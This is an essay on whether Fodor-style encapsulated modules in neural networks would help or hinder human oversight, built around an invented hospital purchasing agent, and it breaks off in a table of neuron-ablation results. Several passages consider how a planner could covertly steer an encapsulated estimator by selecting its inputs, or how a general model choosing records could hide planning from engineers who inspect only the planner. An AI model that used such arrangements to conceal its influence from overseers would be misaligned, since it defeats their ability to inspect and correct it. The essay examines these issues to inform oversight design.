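# Would Informationally Encapsulated Modules in Neural Networks Help or Hinder Oversight?

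## What is an encapsulated module, and who is kept out of it?

A module is a component with its own function within a larger system. It is informationally encapsulated if it can use only its inputs and the information stored inside it, even when the rest of the system holds other relevant information. The philosopher Jerry Fodor introduced the term in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), and philosophers and psychologists have since argued about how much of the human mind it describes.

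The same question arises for neural networks, which are computer programs made of many simple units (neurons) joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of those connections, called weights, until the network does its task well. This process doesn't necessarily divide the network into separate parts. If engineers could build a network out of encapsulated modules, its supervisors might find it easier to check, and it might have fewer ways to mislead them. But a barrier that keeps information out of a module could come with another that keeps people from seeing what the module does, which would make supervision harder.

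### An illusion that survives the ruler

The standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing inward on one line and outward on the other, and the line with the inward arrowheads looks longer. Someone who measures the lines and finds them equal still sees one as longer. Fodor noted in his *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) that wanting the illusion to stop does not help either. He inferred that at least some visual processes have no access to some of the viewer's beliefs and wishes, and he thought this was a good arrangement because "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals."

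The *Precis* also defines a module. Fodor pictures it as a special-purpose computer with its own database, subject to two conditions. First, the module's operations can use only its database and the stimulation currently arriving at the senses. Second, at least some information that another cognitive process can use must be unavailable to the module. Without the second condition, a system whose database held everything the person knew would count as encapsulated, even though no information was kept from it.

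An encapsulated module can be simple or complex. If a trusted friend jabs a finger near your eye, you will blink, however sure you are that the friend means no harm. The blink is encapsulated and involves no inference. Fodor held that perception is also encapsulated but involves a great deal of inference, and he complained that earlier psychologists had taken evidence of inference as evidence that perception could draw on everything a person knows. Quilty-Dunn gives an example in *Attention and Encapsulation*: the visual system works out an object's three-dimensional shape from its shading as if light came from above and slightly to the left. That assumption may be a stored representation or only implicit in the computation, and Quilty-Dunn counts it as part of the system's own store of information either way. The same applies to neural networks, where a module's "database" is mostly its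 weights, which nobody can read like a list.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) reports that adults in Western cultures are more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than their non-Western counterparts, and that hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are nearly immune. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, took this as a sign that years of experience can change how the visual system works. They conceded that none of it shows a belief changing what a person sees at the moment of looking, and encapsulation concerns only that moment. Similarly, a module in a neural network can be encapsulated when it runs, whatever its weights were fitted to during training.

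### A hospital's purchasing agent

An invented example can show what such a barrier would do in a machine. A hospital has an AI purchasing agent with three modules. An estimator reads market data (suppliers' quotes, past prices, delivery times) and forecasts each item's cost and delivery date. A planner uses those forecasts, the budget, the current stock and the managers' instructions to choose the orders. A reporter writes to the managers about what the agent has ordered and why. The managers, and the engineers who maintain the agent for them, are its overseers, the people who watch it from outside to judge and correct it.

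Suppose the engineers encapsulate the estimator. Its forecast for surgical gloves now depends on the market data and on its own weights. If the planner's objective happens to favour one supplier, that preference cannot pull the forecast down. But the barrier stops good information too. The planner may have an email reporting that the supplier's warehouse burned down last night. If the market data do not show it yet, the estimator will go on forecasting delivery on Tuesday, just as the measured lines go on looking unequal. (Encapsulating the planner would be another matter, since Fodor held that reasoning may need to draw on anything a person knows.)

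### Four of Fodor's nine marks

Encapsulation is one of nine properties Fodor associated with modules. The others are domain specificity, mandatory operation, limited central accessibility, speed, "shallow" outputs, a fixed neural architecture, characteristic patterns of breakdown, and a characteristic pace and sequence of development. Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of these properties to an appreciable degree, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes encapsulation as more or less essential. Three of the other properties also matter for oversight.

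Limited central accessibility, or central inaccessibility, restricts what flows out of a module, while encapsulation restricts what flows in. The rest of the system gets the module's output but not its intermediate steps. For example, understanding speech probably involves a long series of representations of sounds, words and grammar, but the listener is conscious only of the final meaning. Writers often treat the two restrictions as one. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, uses "encapsulation" to mean both that modules are cut off from a person's beliefs and that central processes can reach only a module's output. An engineer could impose either restriction alone. The estimator might receive only market data and still pass all its intermediate steps to the reporter, or it might have access to everything in the agent, including the budget and preferences,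 but output only a single number.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes domain specificity, which limits the inputs a mechanism can process, from encapsulation, which limits the information it can use once it has started. Neither domain specificity nor specialisation, which means being used mainly for one kind of task or content, guarantees encapsulation. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006), which proposes defining modules by specialised function, gives the example of an internet search engine, which does one job but has access to the entire internet. Similarly, an estimator that only forecast prices could still use information about the planner's wishes in every forecast. The sub-networks that engineers call "experts" in some language models may also be specialised without being encapsulated.

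A part is dissociable if damaging it harms one ability and leaves the others mostly intact. People with prosopagnosia, for example, have trouble recognising faces but may be otherwise cognitively normal. The evidence is stronger when researchers find a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms task A but spares task B, and removing part B does the reverse. Even a double dissociation shows only that the two abilities depend on different parts. Deleting the estimator would ruin the agent's forecasts and might well leave the reporter's prose unharmed, whether or not the estimator had been reading the budget.

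Engineers use "module" and "encapsulation" in other senses. In machine learning, a module is often a specialised and sparsely connected part of a network. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) notes that a comprehensive 2019 review of modular networks considered only networks of this sort. For software, SEBoK's *Encapsulation (glossary)*, a systems engineering reference, defines encapsulation as isolating a function, or some data and the operations on them, inside a module with a precise specification. The aim is to hide design decisions from the rest of the program, so the practice is closer to central inaccessibility than to anything in Fodor. A team that says it has encapsulated a component may not have limited what the component reads.

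### What counts as an input?

The word "input" is a weak point in Fodor's definition. A neuron computes its output only from its own weights and the numbers that arrive over its incoming connections. If everything that arrives counts as input, every part of every network is encapsulated, even a random handful of neurons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes from "input" any information that a system draws on in the course of its work, since otherwise every system would trivially satisfy the criterion.

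So somebody has to say beforehand what the inputs are. Write $x$ for the inputs on that list, $s$ for the state of the rest of the system, and $f$ for the function the module computes with its own stored information. The module is encapsulated from the rest of the system if

$$f(x, s) = f(x, s') \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every pair of states } s, s'.$$

If the listed inputs are held fixed, the output stays the same whatever else changes. Fodor also requires $s$ to contain something that another part of the system can use. If the list includes every incoming signal, $s$ has no other way to affect the module, so the equation holds automatically.

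The equation requires complete isolation, but a real module may fall short of that and still have no access to the information that matters. Barrett and Kurzban argue that mechanisms are encapsulated or unencapsulated only with respect to certain types of information. This is useful in the hospital case, where an estimator that can read today's date from elsewhere in the agent is less worrying than one that can read which supplier the planner prefers.

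Psychology also has cases of inputs being added to a module's list after the fact. In the McGurk effect, people watch a video of a mouth forming "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and they hear "da". Vision seems to be interfering with a module for speech. A defender of encapsulation can answer that the speech module takes both sight and sound as inputs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this is consistent with the evidence. It finds the same answer much less believable for another illusion, in which a single flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes, because no single specialised system would plausibly take in both. An engineer could likewise explain away any leak in a network by adding whatever leaked to the list of inputs, so a claim of encapsulation is worth testing only if the inputs were listed beforehand.

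*Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation* (Clarke, 2020) offers a principled way to distinguish a module's inputs from its database. The inputs are the changing states that the module functions to analyse, and the database is the fixed body of information it uses to analyse them. In a network, the contrast between changing and fixed is not enough, because the weights stay fixed while the network runs and every incoming signal changes. Every signal would then count as an input, and encapsulation would again be trivial. The module's function is also needed to determine which signals are inputs. The estimator's job is to forecast from market data, so suppliers' quotes are inputs and the planner's budget is not, even if both arrive as numbers over the same connections.

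Clarke argues that a person's thoughts can alter what passes from one perceptual module to the next without breaking the encapsulation of either, because the thoughts never enter either module's database. Quilty-Dunn, writing about attention, similarly distinguishes a process that uses a piece of information from a process affected by some other process that uses it. If the planner chooses which quotes the estimator receives, it can lower the forecast by leaving out the expensive ones. The estimator is still encapsulated by both philosophers' standards, and it also passes the formal test, since the same quotes always give the same forecast. A manager would therefore be wrong to take "encapsulated" to mean "free of the planner's influence".

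### Transformers, and the tools for looking inside them

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning* (2020) describes six layers in the original 2017 design, each with eight "attention heads" that bring in information from the other tokens. Each layer combines the heads' results into a list of 512 numbers and adds it to the token's vector. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, the vector becomes a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it.

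A shared stream makes encapsulation difficult. If the purchasing agent were a single transformer, the estimator, planner and reporter would all use the same stream, and every later layer could read a budget figure that one layer wrote there. A later layer might still ignore the figure, but we would need experiments to find out whether it did.

A network's activations are the numbers its neurons produce while it runs, and researchers have two basic tools for studying them. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained to read particular information from the activations. John Hewitt and Chris Manning used one in 2019 to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from a network's word vectors. *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning* concludes from their result that the network had learned syntax but made no explicit use of it in solving its problems. A successful probe shows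 that information is present, but not what the network does with it. The second tool, ablation, tests use more directly. The researcher switches off or replaces some of the activations and looks at what the network can no longer do.

### Access for the system and access for the overseer

Several questions about access are now in play, and they have separate answers:

1. What can the module use while it works?
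2. What can the rest of the system learn of the module's workings?
3. What can an overseer record?
4. What can an overseer understand?

Encapsulation concerns what information a module can use, and central inaccessibility concerns what the rest of the system can learn about the module. Neither determines what an overseer can learn about it. This is easy to miss with human subjects, because psychologists depend heavily on what people tell them. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one. The effort could have changed what they saw or only what they said. In a follow-up study, researchers told people to go strictly by visual appearance, and the effect disappeared, which suggests that the effort affected their judgments after perception. The researchers had to infer this from a second set of reports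 because they could not read the visual system's output directly.

If the agent runs on the hospital's own machines, the hospital's engineers can record every activation in it, including those of an estimator that gives the reporter only a final price. They can then compare the estimator's forecast with what the reporter later tells the managers. Engineers can therefore inspect a module even when the rest of the system cannot. This access depends on who controls the machines, so a hospital that rents its agent from a vendor may get only the written reports, however the agent's modules are arranged.

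Engineers still have to interpret what they record. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who defends the view that the mind is modular throughout, has argued that a module's workings must stay hidden from other systems if evolution is to modify the module separately, because any system that could read them would have to change whenever they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a monitoring mechanism might work the same way regardless of the details of what it monitored. That reply is plainly right about recording, since software can log activations in the same way whatever they mean. Interpretation is more fragile, because a probe that finds "supply shortage" in the estimator's activations today may find nothing after the engineers retrain it. Even before the retraining, the probe detects only what someone thought to look for. The engineers could have stored every number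 behind the forecast for surgical gloves and still be unable to say why it rose.

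## Can reasoning and planning be encapsulated at all?

Fodor thought that only perceptual and language systems were encapsulated. These systems pass their results to what he called central systems, which determine what a person believes and does, and which he argued could not be encapsulated. If he was right, engineers who manage to encapsulate the hospital agent's estimator should not expect to do the same for its planner.

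The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays out the argument in steps, which run roughly like this:

1. Central systems form beliefs.
2. Forming beliefs is an isotropic and Quinean process.
3. No encapsulated system can carry out an isotropic and Quinean process.
4. So no encapsulated system can form beliefs.
5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. So central systems are not modules.

Fodor reserved the word "module" for systems that are largely encapsulated, so the last two steps mostly reflect how he used the word. The substantive result is that no encapsulated system can form beliefs. Reasoning might still have specialised parts.

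A process is isotropic if anything the thinker knows could turn out to be relevant to it. Fodor wrote that "in principle, our botany constrains our astronomy." When the planner decides how many surgical gloves to order, nobody could list in advance everything that might be relevant. The stock count matters, but so might a flu bulletin, an email about a burst pipe on the surgical ward, or the news that a marathon will pass the hospital on Sunday.

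In a Quinean process, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, the support for a belief depends on properties of the whole body of belief, such as its simplicity or how much of it would have to change to accommodate the new belief. Suppose a supplier's quote implies that gloves now cost ten times as much as last week. The planner could believe it or conclude that someone misplaced a decimal point. No single record is enough to choose between the two. The misplaced decimal is the better conclusion because it leaves nearly everything else the planner knows about suppliers and prices unchanged. This dependence on the whole body of belief is harder to handle than isotropy. A system could handle isotropy by fetching the one record that matters, but it cannot look up how well a conclusion fits with all the records together.

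Fodor modeled ordinary thought on science, where findings in one field sometimes bear on a distant one. Philosophers have cited cases linking astronomy to archaeology and solar physics to evolutionary theory. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2005) objected that Fodor had credited ordinary thought with what the scientific community achieved over millennia. John Morton, another psychologist, wrote in *Too little and too latent* (1985) that Fodor believed in the "integrity of his own belief system" and that he himself had less confidence in his.

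Both objections weaken the Quinean claim more than they weaken isotropy. The first is that people rarely survey everything they believe before buying gloves. But the argument requires only that central processes be fairly global, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A purchasing manager who could not use the news of a warehouse fire would be a bad one, however rare such fires are. Barrett and Kurzban instead question the argument's starting point. They hold that evolution built minds to promote survival and reproduction, which true beliefs only sometimes serve. That might excuse a human planner who fails to consider some relevant information, but it does not excuse a purchasing agent, because the hospital wants the right gloves.

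### Why the planner is the hard part to study

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor suspected that modular systems might be the only cognitive systems we have any "serious hope of understanding". He thought science makes good progress when researchers can isolate a fairly simple part of a whole and find that it behaves much as it did in place.

Encapsulation guarantees that a module given the same inputs will behave the same in a test as it did in deployment, as long as its weights haven't changed. If engineers replay last month's market data to an encapsulated estimator on a laptop, they will get last month's forecasts. To reproduce an unencapsulated planner's output, they would also have to restore everything else it might have consulted. Fodor also expected global processes to have few identifiable structures in the brain, because when every process can reach all the data, there is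 little reason for particular wiring to belong to a particular function.

So the parts that are easiest to understand would be the ones that do not plan. A hospital could understand thoroughly how its agent forecasts prices but know almost nothing about why it buys what it buys. However, Fodor was judging the models that psychologists had in 1983. Engineers, unlike psychologists, can restore a network's exact state and change one record at a time, which makes a global process less hopeless to study. But the number of states worth trying still grows with the amount of information the planner can reach.

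### A mind made of modules

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby and the anthropologist Dan Sperber took the opposite view of central systems, proposing that reasoning and decision-making also consist of modules. This position is known as massive modularity. Sperber's *In defense of massive modularity* (2001) calls his version "an extremist thesis".

Their best-known candidate is a module for detecting cheats. In one experiment that Barrett and Kurzban describe, people received the rule that anyone who has worked for 15 years gets a pension, and had to choose which cards to turn over to see whether someone had broken it. People who imagined themselves as workers tended to look for employers withholding earned pensions, while those who imagined themselves as employers looked for staff drawing pensions they had not earned. Barrett and Kurzban count such results as evidence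 for specialised reasoning about cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the mechanism is separate from other social abilities, because people who lose it have other social impairments. Even if it is separate, the experiment supports specialisation but gives little evidence of encapsulation, because people's answers changed with the role they imagined, which means the mechanism was using that information.

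Cosmides and Tooby also argued more generally that natural selection would have favoured a mind full of modules. Our ancestors faced recurring problems, such as finding food and mates, and specialised modules solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones. Samuels, in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, replies that the main arguments for massive modularity fit a "Library Model of Cognition" equally well. In this model, a few general-purpose devices draw on a library of specialised programs, much as one processor runs both a spreadsheet and a chess game. Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, add that early humans seem to have lived through unstable climates and shifting social conditions, which would have favoured flexibility over ready-made solutions.

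Peter Carruthers argued that the mind is modular because it is a complex product of evolution, which builds complex organisms bit by bit and so needs parts it can change separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two counterexamples from Woodward and Cowie. Evolution cannot change an animal's number of lungs without changing other traits, because the mechanisms that produce two lungs depend on those that produce the body's left-right symmetry. The way brains grow also appears to rule out enlarging one area independently of the others. Evolution also reuses old parts. Feathers, for example, kept animals warm before they served for flight. *Structural flaws* (2008) objects that a modular design is not always the best one, and that the best design need not be the one that evolved.

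Software engineers can ignore the example of the lungs because they can choose to build parts that can be replaced separately. But the design argument would support only separate replacement, not encapsulation, because a team can replace a planner with access to all of the agent's information as easily as one with access to none of it.

In *Moderately massive modularity*, Carruthers described the mind as "massively, but by no means wholly, modular". He came to accept, in *Massively Modular Models of Mind*, that the modules his arguments support "needn't be encapsulated", so he and Fodor no longer disagree about whether central systems are encapsulated in Fodor's sense.

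Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think Fodor and the evolutionary psychologists were never discussing the same thing. They distinguish several levels at which a mind can be described, just as vanilla ice cream can be described by its taste or by its molecules. The intentional level includes a self that consults memories and directs attention, and Fodor's modules are whatever that self can't control. The functional level includes only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the modules of evolutionary psychology are those mechanisms. On their account, each side interpreted the other's claim at the wrong level and found it absurd.

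The philosopher Jonathan Egeland answered in 2024 that most defenders of massive modularity also require modules to be domain specific, and that some of their opponents treat domain specificity as the main test. How much of the mind consists of domain-specific mechanisms is therefore still a real question. Pietraszewski and Wertz also go too far in confining encapsulation to the intentional level. The condition $f(x, s) = f(x, s')$ involves only a module's inputs, its output and the state of everything else, so engineers can ask whether a planner meets it without deciding whether the agent has a central "I".

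### Does fast thinking require a barrier?

Another of Carruthers's arguments, based on the limits on computation, does bear on encapsulation. A mind has to finish its computations in the time available. Suppose the planner holds 300 facts and, before each order, examines every combination of them to see which facts matter together. There are $2^{300}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Carruthers inferred that workable systems must lack access to some of the information around them, and that the mind must therefore consist of such systems.

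He called this kind of restriction wide-scope encapsulation, to distinguish it from Fodor's narrow-scope kind. Let $E$ be all the information held outside a module, and let $A$ be the part of $E$ that the module can draw on while it works. Then

$$\text{narrow-scope: } A = \varnothing \qquad\qquad \text{wide-scope: } A \neq E.$$

A narrow-scope module can use no outside information except its inputs, while a wide-scope module can use some outside information, but not all of it. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) give the wide-scope idea a more practical reading, in which the module can query any small selection of outside information and the selection can change from one occasion to the next.

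Wide-scope encapsulation, the weaker kind, escapes Fodor's argument because a planner that can query any record can use the warehouse email when it matters. But by the formula, even a planner barred from only one record in ten thousand is wide-scope encapsulated. On the practical reading, the planner might be limited to twenty records per order, with no particular record off limits. An overseer told that such a planner is "encapsulated" learns that it reads few records, but not which ones. The bench test also fails, because the planner's output again depends on information held in the rest of the agent. For psychologists, wide-scope modules do less to explain why brain damage can remove one ability and spare the rest.

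Even the weaker barrier may be unnecessary. Samuels pointed out that a system can save time by limiting what it uses, even if it has access to more. Someone with a good index can consult a huge library without reading every book. The planner could follow a rule such as "reorder when stock falls below a week's supply", which requires only two numbers, and still have access to everything else. Carruthers conceded in *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity* (2008) that research on such rules of thumb undermines one of the main arguments for massive modularity, at least as philosophers usually understand the thesis.

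In 2023 the philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson went further and argued that encapsulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for tractable processing. The reorder rule illustrates why it isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient because even a fully encapsulated scheduler that tries every possible order of visiting 50 wards would still have to compare about $3 \times 10^{64}$ routes.

Massive modularity makes thinking tractable by supposing that evolution has already found the right modules. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that this only moves the intractable problem from the thinker to evolution. Engineers who give a planner a short, fixed list of inputs face a version of the same problem, because they have to work out what could matter before the planner runs.

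### Delivering information and putting it back together

The input problem concerns how a system built entirely of specialised modules gets each piece of information to the module that handles it. Fodor thought this required something general. If one module handles triangles and another handles squares, whatever sorts the shapes must accept both, so it is less specialised than either module.

The anthropologist Clark Barrett used an analogy with enzymes to argue that cognitive modules could select their inputs from a shared pool, without anything sorting those inputs first. Enzymes float in a common pool of molecules, and each binds only to molecules that fit its recognition site. Barrett and Kurzban add that light and sound reach both the eyes and the ears, yet the eyes process only light and the ears only sound.

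The answer works, but it depends on wide access. Barrett and Kurzban say such modules can access a great deal of information but process only what meets their criteria. They note that the criteria are formal, so a module can process things it did not evolve to handle, as a face-recognition system may respond to objects that resemble faces. In the hospital agent, an estimator that took anything formatted as a price from a shared pool might well take the planner's budget too. A transformer's residual stream is rather like Barrett's pool, so encapsulation there would depend entirely on how selective each layer was.

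Something also has to combine the modules' outputs. A decision about gloves draws on prices, infection rates, staff rotas and a manager's anger about last month's overspend. Whatever combines them works across domains, which a domain-specific module does not do. Carruthers calls this the domain integration problem and proposes that language solves it. Different modules' results can all be put into sentences, and the language system, itself a module, can join the sentences.

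Woodward and Cowie doubt that any module could handle reasoning and planning. If modules pass results up a fixed chain, the chain will be too rigid for the variety of decisions people make. If a single module integrates the results instead, it must judge which ones matter in the situation, decide what outcome is desirable, and work out which actions will bring it about. That module would be the same thing as Fodor's central processor, and it would face the same problem of finding what is relevant. Woodward and Cowie admit that they cannot explain how people do this either.

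Their objection is strongest against the claim that everything in a mind is specialised. Language may still be a good common format for modules to exchange results in, but some part of the agent has to decide what to say in it, for example that the burst pipe belongs in the discussion of gloves.

### A specialised reasoner with a general supplier

Chandra and colleagues offer a working example of how the parts might work together in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people know and want. This ability looks specialised, but it seems to need unlimited general knowledge, since almost any fact can help a detective judge whether a suspect is lying.

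Chandra and colleagues compare theory of mind to a programming language made for one kind of job. SQL, a language for searching databases, can find cheap two-bedroom apartments although nothing in SQL itself concerns apartments, because whoever sets up the database supplies that knowledge. Similarly, memo, the language they use as their model of theory of mind, has built-in rules for "knows", "wants" and "chooses" but no facts about any particular person or place. The programmer supplies those facts or connects memo to another specialised system. In one demonstration, a memo program used a physics simulator to infer that someone who jumps is probably clearing a wall.

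But in the prototype, a large language model decides which facts to supply. It reads a problem, chooses whether to use memo, and writes a program containing the facts it considers relevant. In one problem, Travis, who lives in San Diego, looks up which University of California campus his friend Rachel attends and then buys a plane ticket. The question is whether he thinks she studies at Irvine. The language model listed nine campuses and scored three ways of travelling to each. Flying to Berkeley got 5, flying to Irvine got −2, and driving to Irvine got 4.

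The memo program then treats Travis as someone who usually picks a high-scoring option. If $U(c, m)$ is the score for travelling to campus $c$ by means $m$, the probability that he chooses $m$ is

$$P(m \mid c) = \frac{e^{\beta U(c, m)}}{\sum_{m'} e^{\beta U(c, m')}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably he picks the best. The program starts with all nine campuses equally likely, so after the ticket each campus's probability is proportional to $P(\text{plane} \mid c)$. With $\beta = 1$, the scores give Irvine a probability of about 0.06 per cent, and the answer is no. Now change a single number, the score for flying to Irvine, from −2 to 5. The same calculation gives about 16 per cent.

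Memo worked the same way both times. Its rules have no access to facts about California, and anyone can check them once and trust them for every problem. But the conclusion still depends on numbers that a general, unencapsulated model chose. Chandra and colleagues have shown that a specialised reasoner can be both encapsulated and useful in an open world. Their prototype does not refute Fodor's claim about belief formation as a whole, because the search for relevant information takes place outside the encapsulated part.

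### Does belief leak into perception?

Critics have also attacked Fodor's claim that perception is encapsulated. If beliefs and wishes shape what people see and hear, perception is no more encapsulated than thought, and the brain offers no model for a sophisticated encapsulated system.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz used speech perception as evidence against Fodor. When an experimenter replaces the "s" in "legislatures" with a cough, listeners still hear the whole word. That result alone is compatible with Fodor's view, since a speech module could contain its own dictionary. But listeners also fill the gap in "The *eel is on the axle" with a "wh" and the gap in "The *eel is on the orange" with a "p". Both "wheel" and "peel" are in the dictionary, so listeners must be using the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

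Critics of encapsulated vision cite experiments in which people reported that desirable objects looked closer, or that grey pictures of objects had a tinge of the colour those objects usually have. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed this literature in 2016 and argued that researchers had mistaken other effects for changes in seeing. A person's judgement or memory may shift while the visual experience stays the same, as seems to have happened with the people who threw heavy balls. Attention explains other cases. Golfers' estimates of hole size vary with how well they play, but things also tend to look larger and closer when people attend to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the case against encapsulated vision is weaker than its proponents suppose. That seems fair for the visual evidence, though the "wheel" and "peel" result is harder to explain away.

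In some theories of the brain, higher levels routinely influence lower ones. In predictive processing, each level constantly predicts the activity of the level below, and the philosopher Andy Clark infers that the line between perceiving and thinking may vanish. Zoe Drayson replies that even if each level influences the next one down, it doesn't follow that the top level influences the bottom. The same inference can fail for a chain of software modules.

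Neither view supports the idea of an encapsulated planner. If Firestone and Scholl are right, the brain has encapsulated perception alongside open-ended thought, as Fodor said, whereas if Prinz is right, it may have very little encapsulation anywhere.

### What an engineer could close off

Encapsulation harms a planner more when more kinds of facts could bear on its task. A chess program can plan from the position and the rules because nothing else affects which moves are legal or who wins. Routine glove orders are almost as self-contained. The hospital could give the planner a fixed list of inputs (stock, budget, forecasts, the managers' instructions) and accept that it will sometimes order from a warehouse that has burned down. Encapsulation does more harm in an epidemic or a strike, when facts that nobody thought to list start to matter.

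The hospital could instead put a general model in front of the planner to choose which records the planner receives, as in the prototype of Chandra and colleagues. The planner could then be strictly encapsulated, but the general model would do much of the planning by choosing the records, just as a planner can steer the estimator's forecast by picking its quotes. Engineers who inspected only the planner would find nothing wrong. The arrangement also handles isotropy better than it handles Quinean reasoning. Twenty well-chosen records can include the crucial email, but they may not be enough to show how badly the resulting plan fits with the other ten thousand.

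Engineers can use a narrower, less demanding barrier that gives the planner access to most of what the agent knows and blocks only one specified kind of information, such as which supplier pays the vendor a commission. Fodor's argument still applies to whatever they block, since any fact could turn out to matter to some decision, but the hospital at least knows which fact it has chosen to withhold from the planner.

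## Do ordinary trained networks contain encapsulated modules?

If training already produced encapsulated modules, engineers could look for them instead of building them. Researchers have searched trained networks for modules mainly by examining the connections, to find groups of neurons that connect mostly to each other, and by switching neurons off, to find groups that matter to only one kind of task. They have found a good deal of specialisation. But a specialised group of neurons may still use information from anywhere in the network, and none of the experiments described below directly checked whether it does.

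### Cutting a network into clusters

Filan (2024) explains in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that researchers want to find modules because they can read a network as a program with several steps only if its parts work independently enough to be understood one at a time.

The earlier work behind that thesis started from the connections. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a web of neurons joined by lines, and gave each line a thickness equal to the size of its weight, ignoring whether the weight was positive or negative. An algorithm divided the neurons into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, and a quantity called the normalised cut measured how cleanly it had divided them:

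$$\text{n-cut}(X_1, \dots, X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the connections between group $i$ and the rest of the network. The volume, $\text{vol}(X_i)$, is the total weight of all connections attached to the group's neurons, counting a connection twice if both its ends are inside the group. For example, a group with 40 units of weight on its internal connections and 20 on connections that leave it has a volume of $2 \times 40 + 20 = 100$, so it adds $20/100 = 0.2$ to the sum. Dividing the normalised cut by the number of groups gives roughly the share of connection weight that leaves a typical group.

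Any uneven set of weights will fall into groups to some extent. The researchers therefore compared each trained network with shuffled copies, which had the same weights in each layer but in random positions.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) had earlier applied this test to small image classifiers, after pruning away 90 per cent of their connections. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing were more clusterable than every one of their 320 shuffled copies. The same was true of seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits, but only one of the ten trained on small photographs. Five of the photograph networks were less clusterable than all their copies. When photograph networks were trained with dropout, which silences random neurons during training, nine out of ten were more clusterable than all their copies. Learning also seemed to matter, since networks that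 memorised random labels became clusterable, whereas networks that failed to learn such labels mostly did not.

However, the clusters were far from separate. When the clothing networks were divided into four groups, about 47 per cent of a typical group's connection weight led outside the group, compared with 50 per cent in the shuffled copies. Dropout lowered the trained networks' figure to 43 per cent. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic".

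In 2021 Filan and colleagues extended the comparison to larger image classifiers, which were more clusterable than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. They also designed a task that ought to reward separate processing. Each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could read each digit independently before adding. Relative to their own shuffled copies, these networks were more clusterable than networks shown two examples of the same digit, but their normalised cuts were no lower. Filan later tested what the clusters did and found that many mattered to the network's performance and responded consistently to particular features of the images, though some did neither.

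A low normalised cut is poor evidence of encapsulation, partly because the measure ignores direction, while encapsulation limits only what flows in. If the hospital agent's estimator sent its forecasts to every other part of the agent, those connections would raise its normalised cut, even if it received nothing but market data. The measure also depends on the weights of connections rather than the information they carry. An estimator could have a thousand strong internal connections and one weak connection that carried the planner's preferred supplier. It would look almost perfectly separate, even though it received the one piece of information the hospital wanted to keep from it.

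### Forty-six tasks in six language models

More recent studies have focused on what neurons do. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for the neurons that mattered most to each of 46 tasks in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (mostly weights). Eight tasks tested language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object would float, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone would feel after losing a competition. The researchers chose these four domains because neuroscientists associate each with a different network in the human brain.

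Every problem had a near-twin with a different answer. For example, "132 − 129 =" has the answer 3, and its twin "130 − 129 =" has the answer 1. Han and colleagues gave each neuron $i$ a score:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

The two $z$ terms are the neuron's activations on the problem and on its twin, and $L$ measures how strongly the model favours the original answer over the twin's. A neuron gets a high score if its activation differs between the two problems and the model's answer is sensitive to that difference. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model.

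They then measured the overlap between two tasks' sets of top neurons by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If two sets are the same size, an overlap of 12.9 per cent means that each shares about 23 of every 100 neurons with the other, so even tasks in the same domain had mostly different top neurons.

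The next experiment tested whether these neurons affected the answers. The researchers took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on another task, and replaced those neurons' activations with the values they would have had on the twin problem. If the neurons that matter for multiplication also carry out subtraction, this swap should push the model's answer to "132 − 129" away from 3 and towards 1. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. The results for each domain, in percentage points, were:

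| Domain of the replaced neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
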